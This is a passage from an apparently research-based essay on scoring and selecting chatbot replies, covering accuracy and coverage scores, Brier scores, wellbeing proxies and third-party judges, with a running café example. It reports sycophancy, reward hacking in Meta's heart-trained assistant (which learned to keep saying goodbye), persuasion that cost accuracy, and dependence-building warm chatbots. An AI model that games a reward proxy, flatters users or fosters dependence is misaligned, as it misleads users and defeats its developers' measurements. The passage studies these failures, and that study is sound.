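Filler is a problem because these tools treat all true claims as equally useful. A common measure of coverage compares the number of supported claims with a fixed target, such as 20, so a café's closing time counts as much as its chance of going out of business. *Beyond Precision* (2026) instead has a language model rate each fact on a list of relevant facts from 1 to 5 for how directly it helps answer the question and how important it is. Coverage can then be weighted by these ratings, by dividing the total weight of the facts in the reply by the total weight of all the facts on the list.

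For the café, the list might give a weight of 5 to the closure rate, 4 to how the user could get their money out, and 1 to the local rent. B and C state only the closure rate, so each scores 5/10, or 0.50. D scores 0, and a reply that gives many local rents and nothing else scores 0.10. Someone has to make the list, and a reply gets no credit for a fact that isn't on it.

Coverage can't replace the share of true claims, because a model can raise its coverage by adding material, whether or not it is right. For training that rewards answers for meeting a checklist, *Eat Your Precision* (2026) adds a second reward for making each part of the answer necessary and correct. In the café example, a score that combined coverage with the share of true claims would reject A and D, but B and C would tie.

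### A preference model instructed to favour the truth

Checking claims is slow. VeriScore originally took about two minutes per reply. Chen and colleagues cut this to under five seconds by running its steps in parallel. Even that is a long wait in a chat, since one extra second of delay shortened conversations in Chai's app.

A faster option is to ask an ordinary preference model to favour truthful replies. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tried this with the preference model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. They left its weights unchanged and began each conversation with a short exchange in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed. An older Claude model wrote 32 replies to each prompt, and the researchers compared the replies that the preference model picked with and without the added exchange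 as they raised the number of candidates from 1 to 32.

The standard scorer consistently picked more sycophantic replies than the truth-prompted one. But selecting with it still reduced two kinds of sycophancy: changing a factual answer to fit the user's belief and repeating the user's mistakes.

In a harder test, users stated one of 266 misconceptions, and Sharma and colleagues told the generator to agree convincingly. It wrote 4,096 replies to each misconception. They also added an oracle, an idealised scorer that always prefers a truthful reply. For the hardest misconceptions, the standard scorer picked a sycophantic reply about 75% of the time and the oracle about 25%. Averaged over all misconceptions, the truth-prompted scorer did somewhat better than the standard one, and the oracle did much better. The oracle's failures must be cases where none of the 4,096 replies corrected the user.

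Those models are now several generations old, but later experiments found similar mixed results with other scorers. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, used an openly available scorer to choose among up to 32 pieces of feedback on a poem. The more candidates it had, the more the feedback followed the user's stated opinion of the poem. They then trained a small classifier to detect sycophancy from the scorer's internal activations, and subtracted its output from the score:

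new score = old score − λ × sycophancy

With this correction, larger pools made the feedback less sycophantic. The method needs access to the scorer's internals, and such classifiers can be unreliable on unfamiliar text.

More recently, Shapira and colleagues tested public preference models on factual questions where the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a previous one. For each question, they scored 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. Best-of-n selection made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the others. A company that looked only at the overall average could miss the topics on which its scorer made users' misconceptions worse.

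The generator also limits accuracy. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) examined 13 versions of open models at different stages of training in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. Models that had only learned to predict text rarely dropped an answer when the user objected, but every version further trained as an assistant sometimes did. When the objection named an alternative, most of these assistant versions gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. So after a user objects, the candidate pool may contain few replies that stand by the right answer.

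### Scoring the beliefs a reply leaves behind

A reply can be true and cover the main facts but still leave the user with the wrong idea. To measure this, the company can score the user's beliefs. Suppose the user states a probability, p, that the café will survive for five years. The Brier score is the squared difference between p and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the café survives and 0 if it closes. Lower scores are better.

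If the café in fact has an even chance of survival, the expected score is:

0.5(1 − p)² + 0.5p² = (p − 0.5)² + 0.25

The 0.25 reflects the uncertainty about the café itself, which no reply can remove. The squared term measures how far the user's belief is from the true chance. The user starts with a belief of 0.80.

| Reply | User's belief after reading | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.41 |
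| B | 0.55 | 0.2525 |
| C | 0.75 | 0.3125 |
| D | 0.80 | 0.34 |

The layer sends B because it has the lowest score. D, which had the highest share of true claims, leaves the user as overconfident as before. C states the same risk as B, but its talk of courage keeps the user more hopeful than the facts justify.

This target still rewards influence, since B beats D by changing the user more. But it rewards only moving the user's estimate towards the café's real chance of survival, which the reply can't alter by changing the user. If the user's estimate had already been 0.50, any reply that moved it would have scored worse than one that left it alone.

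But the Brier score doesn't account for how the reply changed the belief. Imagine a fifth reply that invents failed cafés on the same street and brings the user's belief down to exactly 0.50. Its expected score is 0.25, slightly better than B's. If users tend to discount warnings, the target will favour exaggerated ones. The company could prevent some of this by first rejecting replies with too many false claims. It would be harder to rule out a better-written C that brought the user to 0.55, tied with B, and still persuaded them to care less about losing the money.

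To use this measure, engineers would need a model that predicts the user's belief after each candidate reply. They could train it by asking a sample of users for probabilities before and after a reply. They wouldn't need to know each café's true chance, because with enough cases the average Brier score against real outcomes is lowest when people's probabilities are right. But many questions have no outcome that anyone can record. And because the model predicts how replies change beliefs, someone could also use it to choose the most persuasive reply.

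### Persuasion with mostly true claims

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, built a system that selects replies for their persuasiveness. They ran three experiments with 76,977 UK adults on conversations about political issues, in which language models were instructed to win people over to a given position. In some conversations, a version of GPT-4o trained on 56,283 earlier conversations scored at least 12 candidate replies at each turn by how far it predicted they would change the person's mind.

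With open models, this selection increased persuasion by 2.32 points on a 100-point opinion scale but reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points. With commercial models, it increased persuasion by only 0.63 points on average, possibly because their candidate replies were more alike and left the scorer less to choose from.

Other changes reduced accuracy more. Instructing models to argue with facts and evidence made them 27% more persuasive than simply telling them to be persuasive. But with this instruction, 62% of claims by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% with other instructions. GPT-4o with web search rated the claims' accuracy, and its ratings of 198 messages agreed fairly closely with those of professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.84).

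The evidence suggests that the models did not persuade people by lying. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a Llama model to make up information, its claims became less accurate but not significantly more persuasive. Persuasion rose by about 0.30 points with each additional checkable claim, and the number of false claims made no clear difference once the total was taken into account. Overall, the checker rated 81% of claims as accurate. The inaccuracy was probably a side effect of producing so many claims.

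Selecting for accuracy would therefore make such a model more truthful but not necessarily less persuasive. A score that rewards detail, as Chen and colleagues' does, favours the dense, factual style that changed the most minds. A reply in that style is good advice if its facts give a fair picture. In the persuasion study, though, the models argued for only one side, and more than a third of GPT-4o's effect on people's opinions remained a month later.

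Reply A about the café could mislead in the same way without making a false claim. It might mention the busy street, the friend's years of experience and the growing demand for coffee, but leave out how often cafés close. Its share of true claims would be 1.00, and the user might still end up at 0.90. Coverage would reveal the omission if the closure rate was on the list of important facts, and the Brier score would reveal it if someone had asked about survival. Both depend on the company knowing what the user most needs to know. On political questions, people on different sides would list different facts as important.

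### Values, interpretation and shared errors

B and C don't differ on any matter of fact. C's suggestion that a loss would be part of being courageous can't be true or false in the way a closure rate can, and a tool like VeriScore would discard it before checking any claims. This is why B and C tie at 0.95, although C puts pressure on the user. If engineers break such ties with the predicted immediate reaction, C wins by 0.80 to 0.60, and the accuracy score would have removed the false claims but not the pressure.

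People struggle to agree on whether a claim is accurate, even when they can check it against a specific text. *FECT* (2025) asked two annotators whether AI-generated interpretations of customer-service conversations were factual. Their agreement was only 0.28, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and detailed guidelines raised it to 0.58. Whether the user should risk their savings for a friend is much harder to settle by checking a text. A company can limit its accuracy score to the factual parts of a reply, but then it needs another way to judge the rest.

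Accuracy scores are least reliable when the checker shares the generator's mistakes. The two may be the same model, or may have learned from the same web pages. Searching doesn't help if the most prominent pages repeat the same mistake. Suppose nine in ten of the generator's replies contain a popular myth about café failures, and the checker accepts the myth and rejects the truth. With one candidate, the user has a 10% chance of reading the correct figure. With four, the layer sends the correct figure only if all four candidates contain it, which happens once in 10,000 messages. Engineers are unlikely to notice this from the scores, since the replies with the myth look perfect. They would need experts to check claims in a sample of the highest-scoring replies against sources the software didn't use.

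## Long-run wellbeing proxies

The accuracy score could not separate B from C, because both state the café's risk correctly. A company could try to separate them by asking which reply leaves the user better off later. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, define wellbeing as how much a conversation supports a person's functioning and the course of their life over days, weeks or longer, rather than how they feel when it ends.

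The software has to choose a reply within seconds, weeks before the effects on wellbeing appear. As with endorsement on reflection, engineers can collect later outcomes from past users and train a scorer to predict them. But a verdict on a reply is at least about that reply, whereas a person's wellbeing next month also depends on their job, health, family and hundreds of other messages.

Suppose one reply changes wellbeing a month later by 0.01 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people differ from the average). To detect that effect reliably, a company would have to compare about 157,000 people who received the reply with as many who didn't. It would then have to do the same for every other kind of reply. Anderson and colleagues call this a credit-assignment problem, and observe that developers train on whatever signal is plentiful when the real outcome is rare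 and noisy. So companies use proxies, such as mood the next day or return visits.

### What each proxy rewards

The table lists the main proxies that companies use or researchers propose and, for each, one way a reply could raise it without helping the user.

| Proxy | What the company records | A reply that raises it without helping |
|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing questionnaire | Answers to standard questions some weeks later | One that leads the user to describe the same life more cheerfully |
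| Regret | Whether the user wishes they had acted differently | One that steers the user away from any choice whose results they would see |
| Progress towards a stated goal | The user's reports, or records such as savings | One that talks the user into an easier goal |
| Retention | Whether the user comes back | One that makes the user feel unable to cope alone |
| Time away from the product | Hours spent elsewhere | One that is curt enough to drive the user off |

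OpenAI combines several of these proxies. In its August 2025 statement of aims, it said that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether users leave having done what they came for, and that less time in the product is often a sign that the product worked. It also began reminding users to take breaks during long sessions. It counts daily, weekly and monthly returns as evidence of usefulness too, and expects people whom ChatGPT has helped to keep subscribing.

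These measures can conflict. People have no reason to come back about a problem ChatGPT has solved for good, but they will come back every week if they can no longer write a difficult email alone. OpenAI's statement gives no weights for such cases. It ends with a broader test of whether we would feel reassured if someone we love turned to ChatGPT for support. A person could judge that after reading a conversation, but a selection layer would need another proxy for that judgment.

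Questionnaires look safer because psychologists have checked that the answers agree with other signs of how people are doing. For studies of chatbots, Anderson and colleagues suggest the PERMA Profiler, which covers several parts of a flourishing life, and the Satisfaction with Life Scale. But questions differ in how easily a chatbot's replies could change the answers. People judge their satisfaction with life by their own standards, which months of conversation could shift, but a chatbot can't raise the actual number of friends someone saw last month just by changing how they feel about it.

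A proxy is also safer as a check than as a target. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long-Term User Value* (2025), a policy brief on recommender systems, recommends ranking by what users say they want and using outside surveys of regret to check whether the ranking serves them. If the layer never selects for low regret, it does not directly favour replies that merely talk people out of regretting things. The brief also says that a behaviour does not count as a sign of long-term value just because it correlates with another such sign.

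### When an early sign predicts a later benefit

Statisticians have worked on this problem for decades, mainly because drug trials can take years. A researcher who can't wait to see whether patients live longer may measure something that changes sooner, such as blood pressure, as a surrogate for the outcome. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out when this is valid. For a chat product, let Z be the rule that chooses the reply, M the user's mood the next day, and L their wellbeing a month later. Mood must predict later wellbeing, and it must also satisfy:

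P(L | M, Z) = P(L | M)

Once we know a person's next-day mood, knowing which rule chose their reply doesn't help us predict how they will be doing in a month. Any effect of the rule on later wellbeing has to show up in that mood.

A single early sign rarely meets this condition. The economist Susan Athey and colleagues therefore proposed combining several into a "surrogate index", which is the outcome that past data would lead us to expect from all the early signs together:

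index = E[L | early signs, background facts about the person]

The estimated benefit of a new rule is the average index under that rule minus the average under the old one. This estimate requires the same independence condition, now conditional on all the early signs and background facts. It also requires that the link between early signs and later outcomes has not changed since the company collected the data.

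Selecting replies for a proxy that correlates with long-run wellbeing won't necessarily improve wellbeing. In heart medicine, for example, patients with irregular heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die, so doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed the irregular beats. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, two of those drugs did suppress the beats, but patients taking them died more often than patients on a placebo.

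A chat product could make the same mistake. In an invented example, mood and wellbeing are both scored from 0 to 10. In past data, each extra point of next-day mood goes with 0.4 points of extra wellbeing a month later. The company starts selecting replies for predicted mood, and average mood rises by 0.5 points. The predicted gain in wellbeing is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 points, but whether users get that gain depends on how the replies raised their mood.

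| What raised next-day mood by 0.5 | Predicted gain in a month | True gain in a month |
|---|---|---|
| Help that solved part of a problem | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Reassurance that wears off | 0.2 | 0 |
| Reassurance that delayed a needed decision | 0.2 | −0.1 |

In the middle row, a user is at 7.0 the next day but would have been at 6.5 without the reassurance. A month later, the user is doing as well as people at 6.5 usually do, which is 0.2 lower than others who were at 7.0. The rule that chose the reply caused this gap, which breaks the condition.

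Selection makes this failure more likely. In the past data, most good moods had ordinary causes, such as a solved problem or a decent night's sleep, and those causes tend to last. Best-of-n selects the reply with the highest predicted mood, whatever the cause. If reassuring replies raise predicted mood more easily than useful ones, they will be chosen more often and mood will become a worse predictor as the layer uses it, so a proxy that works with four candidates may fail with sixteen.

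Measuring more early signs, such as whether the user took a practical step, would make it easier to distinguish reassurance from help. The company should also test the prediction directly, for example by randomly assigning users to the old rule or the new one for a month and comparing their wellbeing at the end. If wellbeing has a standard deviation of 2 points, about 1,600 people in each group would be enough to detect a gain of 0.2. This trial is practical because it tests the whole layer over many messages rather than measuring the effect of each reply.

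### Meta's love reactions

Meta trained its assistant on love reactions (heart emojis) as a proxy for long-term satisfaction. According to *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, its researchers measured satisfaction by retention, meaning whether a new user was still active 8 to 14 days after their first day. They compared love reactions, thumbs-up and thumbs-down, controlling for factors such as how many messages the person had sent on the first day. Love reactions had the strongest positive link with retention, so the researchers chose them.

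Users give a heart to about one message in a thousand. The researchers gathered a million examples, a tenth of which had hearts, and trained a small model to predict the chance that a reply would receive one. Across ten earlier versions of the assistant, the model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the rate of hearts in live tests.

They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, using best-of-4 selection to pick the training replies. All three versions had a reward weight of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety. The weight for the predicted-heart score was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. In a live test, each version answered at least a million messages.

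| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% rise is statistically clear but small in absolute terms, from about 100 hearts per 100,000 messages to 128. The replies had become more cheerful, with more exclamation marks, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

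The rise in "bye" was reward hacking. People often give a heart when they end a conversation happily, and messages with "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to have received one, so training made the model produce more goodbyes. When one user typed gibberish, the version with the highest weight replied with good wishes and a goodbye, and it did so again after each of the user's next messages. Replies from both versions trained on hearts also contained about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline's. An assistant that keeps ending conversations would look like an improvement if measured by time away from the product.

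The published results of the live test cover hearts but not retention, so they don't show whether retention rose too. There is reason to doubt that it did, because people who already like the assistant probably both give more hearts and stay longer, and prompting other users to give more hearts wouldn't make them stay. Retention is also only another proxy for satisfaction, and a weaker one for wellbeing. The researchers found that their model was poor at telling factual replies from false ones, and warned against using it without separate checks on helpfulness, accuracy and safety.

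### Trials that measured wellbeing later

Four research groups have run experiments on how chatbots affect people's wellbeing or relationships. None tested a selection layer, but their results are relevant to which early signs a scorer could trust.

Mood is the best-studied proxy for long-run wellbeing. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a study that assigned 2,028 UK adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers used a steering vector, a set of numbers added to the model's internal activations, to make it more or less "relationship-seeking". The warmer versions joked, claimed to have feelings and took a personal interest in the user, while the colder ones were formal and distant. The researchers also randomly assigned participants to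 discuss either emotional or political topics.

People's mood after each conversation was 2.5 points higher on a 100-point scale with the warmer versions, though this benefit shrank over the month. After four weeks, emotional health (depression, anxiety and general wellbeing) was the same in both groups (difference 0.00 standard deviations, 95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05). Social health (loneliness and social contact) did not differ significantly either. This is close to the invented case, since mood rose but there was no measurable benefit later. The match isn't exact, because Kirk and colleagues report mood just after a conversation, not the next day, and their data are also consistent with a true gain below 0.05 standard deviations.

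People who discussed emotional matters liked the chatbot 3.9 points more in the first session than people who discussed politics, but at the end of the month their emotional health was slightly worse, by 0.06 standard deviations (p = .033). A scorer trained on first impressions would have favoured the emotional conversations, even though they did slightly less for people.

Return visits would be an even worse guide. In the first session, people found the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones, but by the twentieth the gap had fallen to 4. The warmer versions also increased people's sadness when conversations ended by 6 points on average, and their intention to seek AI companionship in future by 5.8. Psychologists distinguish liking something from wanting it, and for 23% of all participants, wanting rose while liking fell. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23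 people given a warmer version instead of a colder one, one more person developed this pattern. Such a user may well return every day, which a company that measures retention would count as success.

Engagement, attachment and demand for companionship all peaked at a moderate setting of warmth, about halfway between the model's normal behaviour and the warmest version. The median chatbot released in 2025 was already only a little below that setting. A layer that selected replies for return visits would therefore not need to send anything strange or gushing.

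A company can also ask within weeks whether people followed the advice they got, but their answers may not track their wellbeing. The UK trial by Luettgau and colleagues compared eight versions of GPT-4o that discussed a personal problem with a control version that discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks after a single conversation, 75.6% of the first group said they had followed its advice, against 59.5% of the control group, but the groups did not differ in wellbeing. Right after the conversation, the first group had felt slightly worse than the control group (by 0.09 on the study's combined scale). By the follow-up, the difference had shrunk to 0.02, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.04.

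Within each group, people who followed the advice improved more than those who didn't. This was as true of advice about hobbies as of advice about health or relationships, which suggests that people who are ready to change something both follow advice and feel better. The trial doesn't fully rule out following advice as a surrogate for wellbeing. Followers in the advice group improved by 0.11 more than non-followers, and the chatbot raised the share of followers by 16 percentage points. If the link were causal, the predicted gain would be 0.11 × 0.16, or about 0.02, which lies within the interval the trial found. Even then, a company would benefit little from selecting for such a small effect.

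How often people follow advice is somewhat related to its quality. *Tailored to you* cites an experiment in which people followed an AI system's moral advice less often when it gave bad reasons. But in an exploratory analysis, Luettgau and colleagues found that people also followed advice more often in conversations with more flattery. A scorer that predicted compliance could therefore learn to favor either good reasons or flattery.

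*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe et al., 2025) describes a trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, practical or freely chosen topics. People who spent more time using ChatGPT ended the study lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable.

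The link between longer use and loneliness may not justify rewarding time away from the chatbot, because the study didn't assign anyone to use it for longer, and lonely people may talk to chatbots more. If so, a layer that shortened conversations would reduce usage without reducing loneliness. The sample may also be unusual, since fewer than four in ten of the 2,539 people who joined finished the study.

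Phang and colleagues also found that measures of wellbeing can disagree. Over the month, participants on average became less lonely but spent less time with other people. Among people with the same amount of use, personal conversations were associated with more loneliness but less dependence than open-ended ones. A company selecting for low loneliness could therefore send different replies from one selecting for low dependence, and both could say they were selecting for wellbeing.

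All three trials compared one way of using a chatbot with another, so they can show which way left people better off, but they can't reliably show whether people would have been better off without a chatbot.

### When the harm falls on someone else

Selecting replies for the user's wellbeing also ignores their effects on other people. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, studied advice about quarrels, where a reply that comforts the user can hurt the other person. Across the 11 models they tested, AI systems endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. They then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o over eight rounds of messages. Half used a version that took their side, and the rest used one that did not.

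Participants who used the agreeing version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale and were about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated its replies 9% higher for quality and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. Selecting replies by thumbs-up ratings or return visits would have favoured the version that made reconciliation less likely. In the 2026 *Science* paper, Cheng and colleagues reported three experiments with 2,405 participants and the same main result.

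The experiments are limited evidence about ordinary chatbots. The researchers told the comparison version to treat the user's actions as unreasonable and morally unacceptable, so its unusual harshness may explain part of the gap. They also measured intentions straight after the conversation, and "dependence" in the title refers to trust and willingness to return, not to a habit observed over time. Still, the experiments show that a single conversation can change how people judge their own behaviour, and that people like the version that flatters that judgement.

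Asking users about their own wellbeing a month later might miss harm to other people. A user who never apologised to their sister may feel fine, and the survey doesn't include the sister.

### The café after two weeks

Suppose the company trains a scorer to predict, on a scale from 0 to 1, the user's mood two weeks after the café conversation. The scores are invented.

| Reply | State of the user after two weeks | Predicted mood |
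|---|---|---|
| A | Excited about the plan and unaware of the risk | 0.60 |
| B | Aware of the risk and still working out what they can afford to lose | 0.55 |
| C | Aware of the risk and proud of facing it | 0.70 |
| D | Still without an answer | 0.45 |

The layer sends C. Two weeks is too short for the café to fail, so A is not penalized for its omission, and B's warning counts only as a source of worry. Waiting a year would remove A's advantage but probably not C's, which is also the case with later endorsement.

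C is easier to defend under this target than under the earlier ones. If wellbeing consists of feeling good, a person who loses their savings and isn't much troubled is better off than one who is miserable about it, and C deserves credit for the difference. If wellbeing depends on getting what one cared about, such as security in old age, the loss is just as bad and C has only hidden it. Anderson and colleagues mention both kinds of theory without committing to one, though they treat good feelings as an incomplete and sometimes misleading guide. A company has to choose, because selecting replies by mood scores would give different results from selecting them by savings records.

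Testing whether a target rewards influence over the user is harder for wellbeing than for accuracy. An accuracy score can ignore the user's later state, but that state is part of what a wellbeing score is supposed to measure. A reply that helps someone sleep has changed them and should get credit for it. The test therefore has to look for replies that improve the user's reported wellbeing without improving their life, and people disagree about which replies those are. Mood at two weeks clearly fails the test, because a reply can raise it by withholding bad news.

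### An opt-in mode for wellbeing

Anderson and colleagues propose that AI companies should offer at least one widely available, opt-in mode built and tested for users' long-term wellbeing. They argue for this without reporting an experiment. They accept immediate preference as a reasonable target for coding or summarising, but want a different one when people ask for help with their lives. The user would choose one of three roles for the assistant: a concierge, which carries out requests; a collaborator, which thinks the problem through with the user; or a coach, which challenges them. When the assistant disagreed, it would briefly explain why, citing the evidence or the user's own goals, and the user could overrule it.

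They describe three kinds of signal for training such a mode, each harder to obtain than the last. The first is features of a single reply that psychologists associate with wellbeing, such as whether it helps the user tolerate uncertainty, invites them to see another person's side, and offers support without endorsing their view. The second is a model's prediction, from part of a conversation, of how things will turn out. The third comes from following up with users and comparing whole conversations by whether they ended in less regret or more clarity.

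A selection layer could check each candidate for the easily measured features, or use the predictive model to estimate the outcome with that candidate added to the conversation. The easily measured features would probably favour B in the café example, because B leaves the decision open, whereas C mixes support with endorsement. In an exploratory analysis, Cheng and colleagues found that the agreeing chatbot mentioned the other person's perspective less often, which gives these features some support. But they are also proxies, so with enough candidates the layer may select replies that add a token sentence about the sister's feelings and still take the user's side. Anderson and colleagues say that researchers would first have to check such features against real outcomes.

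They also ask companies to say what each mode optimises for, to repeat the same wellbeing tests after every major update, and to watch for patterns across conversations, such as repeated requests for reassurance. Someone who keeps asking whether a date who has gone quiet is still interested may get a kind and reasonable answer each time, but together the answers may delay them from looking honestly at the situation. A scorer that rates one reply at a time can't detect this pattern unless it sees the history.

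They consider the objection that companies could leave the model unchanged and handle wellbeing in the product around it. They reply that a model trained for approval will keep counteracting such additions. Selection layers have a similar problem. If the generator rarely produces replies that challenge the user, a coach mode that relies only on selection will have few of them to send.

The most serious objection is paternalism. To score wellbeing, a company has to decide what a good life involves. People disagree about that, and unlike bias in an accuracy score, the disagreement can't be settled by checking the facts. A user who asks for help with a risky plan may get a lecture instead, or be subtly pushed towards a life the company considers healthier. A company that tracks regret, sleep and friendships would also know a great deal about the people it was trying to influence.

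Anderson and colleagues answer that the user chooses the mode, can see the reasons for any disagreement, and can overrule the assistant or switch the mode off. They want follow-up questions to be voluntary and to collect as little information as possible. They concede that some paternalism remains, since default settings and labels also steer people, and they want companies to audit those choices too. They add that optimising a product for engagement isn't neutral either, because it also affects people's lives in the long run, without anyone checking how.

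The reply is convincing about permission. Someone who asks a coach to challenge them has no grounds for complaint when it does, and most people accept the same from a doctor or a teacher. The reply is less convincing about influence, because a user who agrees to a mode that aims at their wellbeing hasn't agreed to every method of raising a wellbeing score. Few would expect their score to rise because the software had made them care less about their savings. Users who have become dependent on the coach most need the right to leave, but it protects them least because they are unlikely to want to switch the coach off.

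When a user turns the mode on, the company could narrow the permission by asking which changes they want. Someone who writes "help me worry less about money" has invited something like C, unlike someone who writes "help me keep my savings safe." The company would also have to ignore the mode's popularity when making decisions about the scorer, because a good coach will lose some users by telling them things they don't want to hear.

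## Approval from a third-party judge

A reply can raise a user's wellbeing score by changing how they feel about their life, because the score partly measures that feeling. If a judge other than the user rates the candidate replies, their scores no longer depend directly on pleasing the user. A person can't read and rate four replies while the user waits, so in practice the judge is a language model or a preference model.

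Another advantage, noted in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), is that a model in training usually knows nothing about the annotator who will rate its replies, so it can only learn tricks that work on annotators in general. With users, it can pick up clues about each person from the conversation and adapt to them. Judges can still have weaknesses, though, and if one judge rates the replies for every user, its weaknesses affect all of them.

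### Keeping the user's approval out of the score

To keep the judge independent, engineers have to withhold the predicted reaction from it. A judge that reads "users would rate this reply 0.90" will probably treat that as a sign of quality. Engineers also can't train the judge on users' approval, or it will learn to predict that approval. The company has to give the judge a written standard as well. Without one, a judge model relies on the preferences it acquired in training, and most chat models have learned partly from people's comparisons of replies, which somewhat favour agreement.

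*EigenBench* (2025), a method for comparing how well models follow a set of values, shows how a judge can use such a standard. The judge model reads a constitution (a list of principles), a scenario and one reply, then writes down how well the reply fits the principles. In a later step, it reads the constitution again and compares two replies. A selection layer could evaluate its candidate replies the same way.

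Suppose the café judge first uses a general standard that replies should be helpful, honest and supportive. The company then adds a rule to mark down any reply that puts pressure on the user's values. The scores are invented.

| Reply | General standard | With the rule against pressure |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| C | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| D | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Under the general standard, the judge gives A a low score for omitting the risk. C scores slightly higher than B because it states the same risk and adds encouragement, which the judge counts as support, so the layer sends C. With the rule against pressure, C's score drops to 0.40 and the layer sends B.

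Neither standard rewards a reply for influencing the user, because the judge scores C before the user reads it. C gets the same score whether or not the user ends up caring less about the money. Influential replies can still win, though. C wins under the general standard because a passage that would move the user can also appeal to the judge.

### How often a judge picks the best reply

A judge can do well in ordinary tests and still choose badly among replies to the same prompt. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four replies to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena and compared its scores with reference scores supplied with the data. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.47 across all the replies, which many teams would accept, but only 0.27 among replies to the same prompt.

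The first figure is higher because some prompts get better replies than others from every model. These differences made up 74% of the variation in GPT-5's scores and 81% in the reference scores. Recognising that a question is hard improves the overall correlation but doesn't help a selection layer choose among answers to that question.

Landesberg measures what selection achieves by the share of the possible gain that it recovers:

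recovery = (quality of the judge's choice − quality of a random choice) / (quality of the best choice − quality of a random choice)

All three quantities are averages over many prompts. In an example from the paper, four replies have true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. Choosing at random gives an average quality of 0.74, and always choosing the best reply gives 0.90. GPT-5 recovered 21% of the possible gain over random choice in the main test, which would mean an average quality of about 0.78 in this example. It picked the best reply 32% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing.

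Ties caused much of the problem. GPT-5 could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 values, and it gave two replies to the same prompt the same score in 67% of comparisons. When Landesberg showed it two replies together and asked which was better, ties almost disappeared and recovery rose from 21% to 61%. That test included some deliberately bad replies, which are easy to reject, and the improvement did not always carry over to choosing among four replies. Comparing every pair also takes more computing, since four replies require 6 comparisons and sixteen require 120.

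*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) tested two judge models. A generator with fixed weights wrote several answers to each question, a judge chose one, and a separate model graded the choice. The chosen answers scored 7.8 points higher than a single answer when there were four candidates, and 17.2 points higher when there were forty. However, one of the judges came from the same model family as the grader, so those two may have favored similar answers.

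Software tests sometimes show that a judge's approval is poor evidence that an answer works. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) describes judges choosing the best of 16 programs without running them. Selection made the judges' scores overstate how many of the chosen programs worked, even though nobody had trained the generator to please the judges. A one-word change that made the instructions more lenient caused some judges to go from rejecting too many working programs to approving far too many broken ones.

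A third-party judge may also miss a problem with a reply that the user knows about. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) collected real conversations in which users had complained about a reply. They had a model revise each reply twice, once with the complaint and once without it. They then took the cases where only the revision made with the complaint fixed the problem, and asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to choose between the two revisions without seeing the complaint. It chose the corrected reply 34% of the time when a large model had written the revisions and 54% when a small one had.

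Those figures depend on Gemini's judgment, made after reading the complaint, of whether each revision had fixed the problem. Human agreement with those judgments was weak. In a second test, Don-Yehiya and colleagues planted the errors themselves, so they knew what needed fixing, and human agreement was much better. In that test, Gemini chose the corrected reply 55% of the time for the large model and 81% for the small one. The large model could repair most errors unaided, so the remaining errors were hard to notice, and Gemini had trouble with them too.

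A company can use what users say without rewarding their approval. If a user writes that an earlier answer overlooked a tax deadline, the judge can check whether the new candidates mention it. Some complaints apply only to the user who makes them, as in Don-Yehiya and colleagues' example of someone who asks for a pasta recipe and later adds that it should be vegan. The judge needs that information, but not a prediction of how pleased the user will be with the recipe.

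### Replies that take over the user's decisions

In a 2026 study of Claude conversations, Sharma and colleagues found high thumbs-up ratings where users had adopted false beliefs. They also tested whether a scorer would favour replies that weaken the user's judgement. They call a reply disempowering if it supports a false belief, makes a value judgement on the user's behalf, or directs the user's actions without regard for what the user cares about. Such a reply might confirm a conspiracy theory, declare the user's partner toxic, or order the user to leave.

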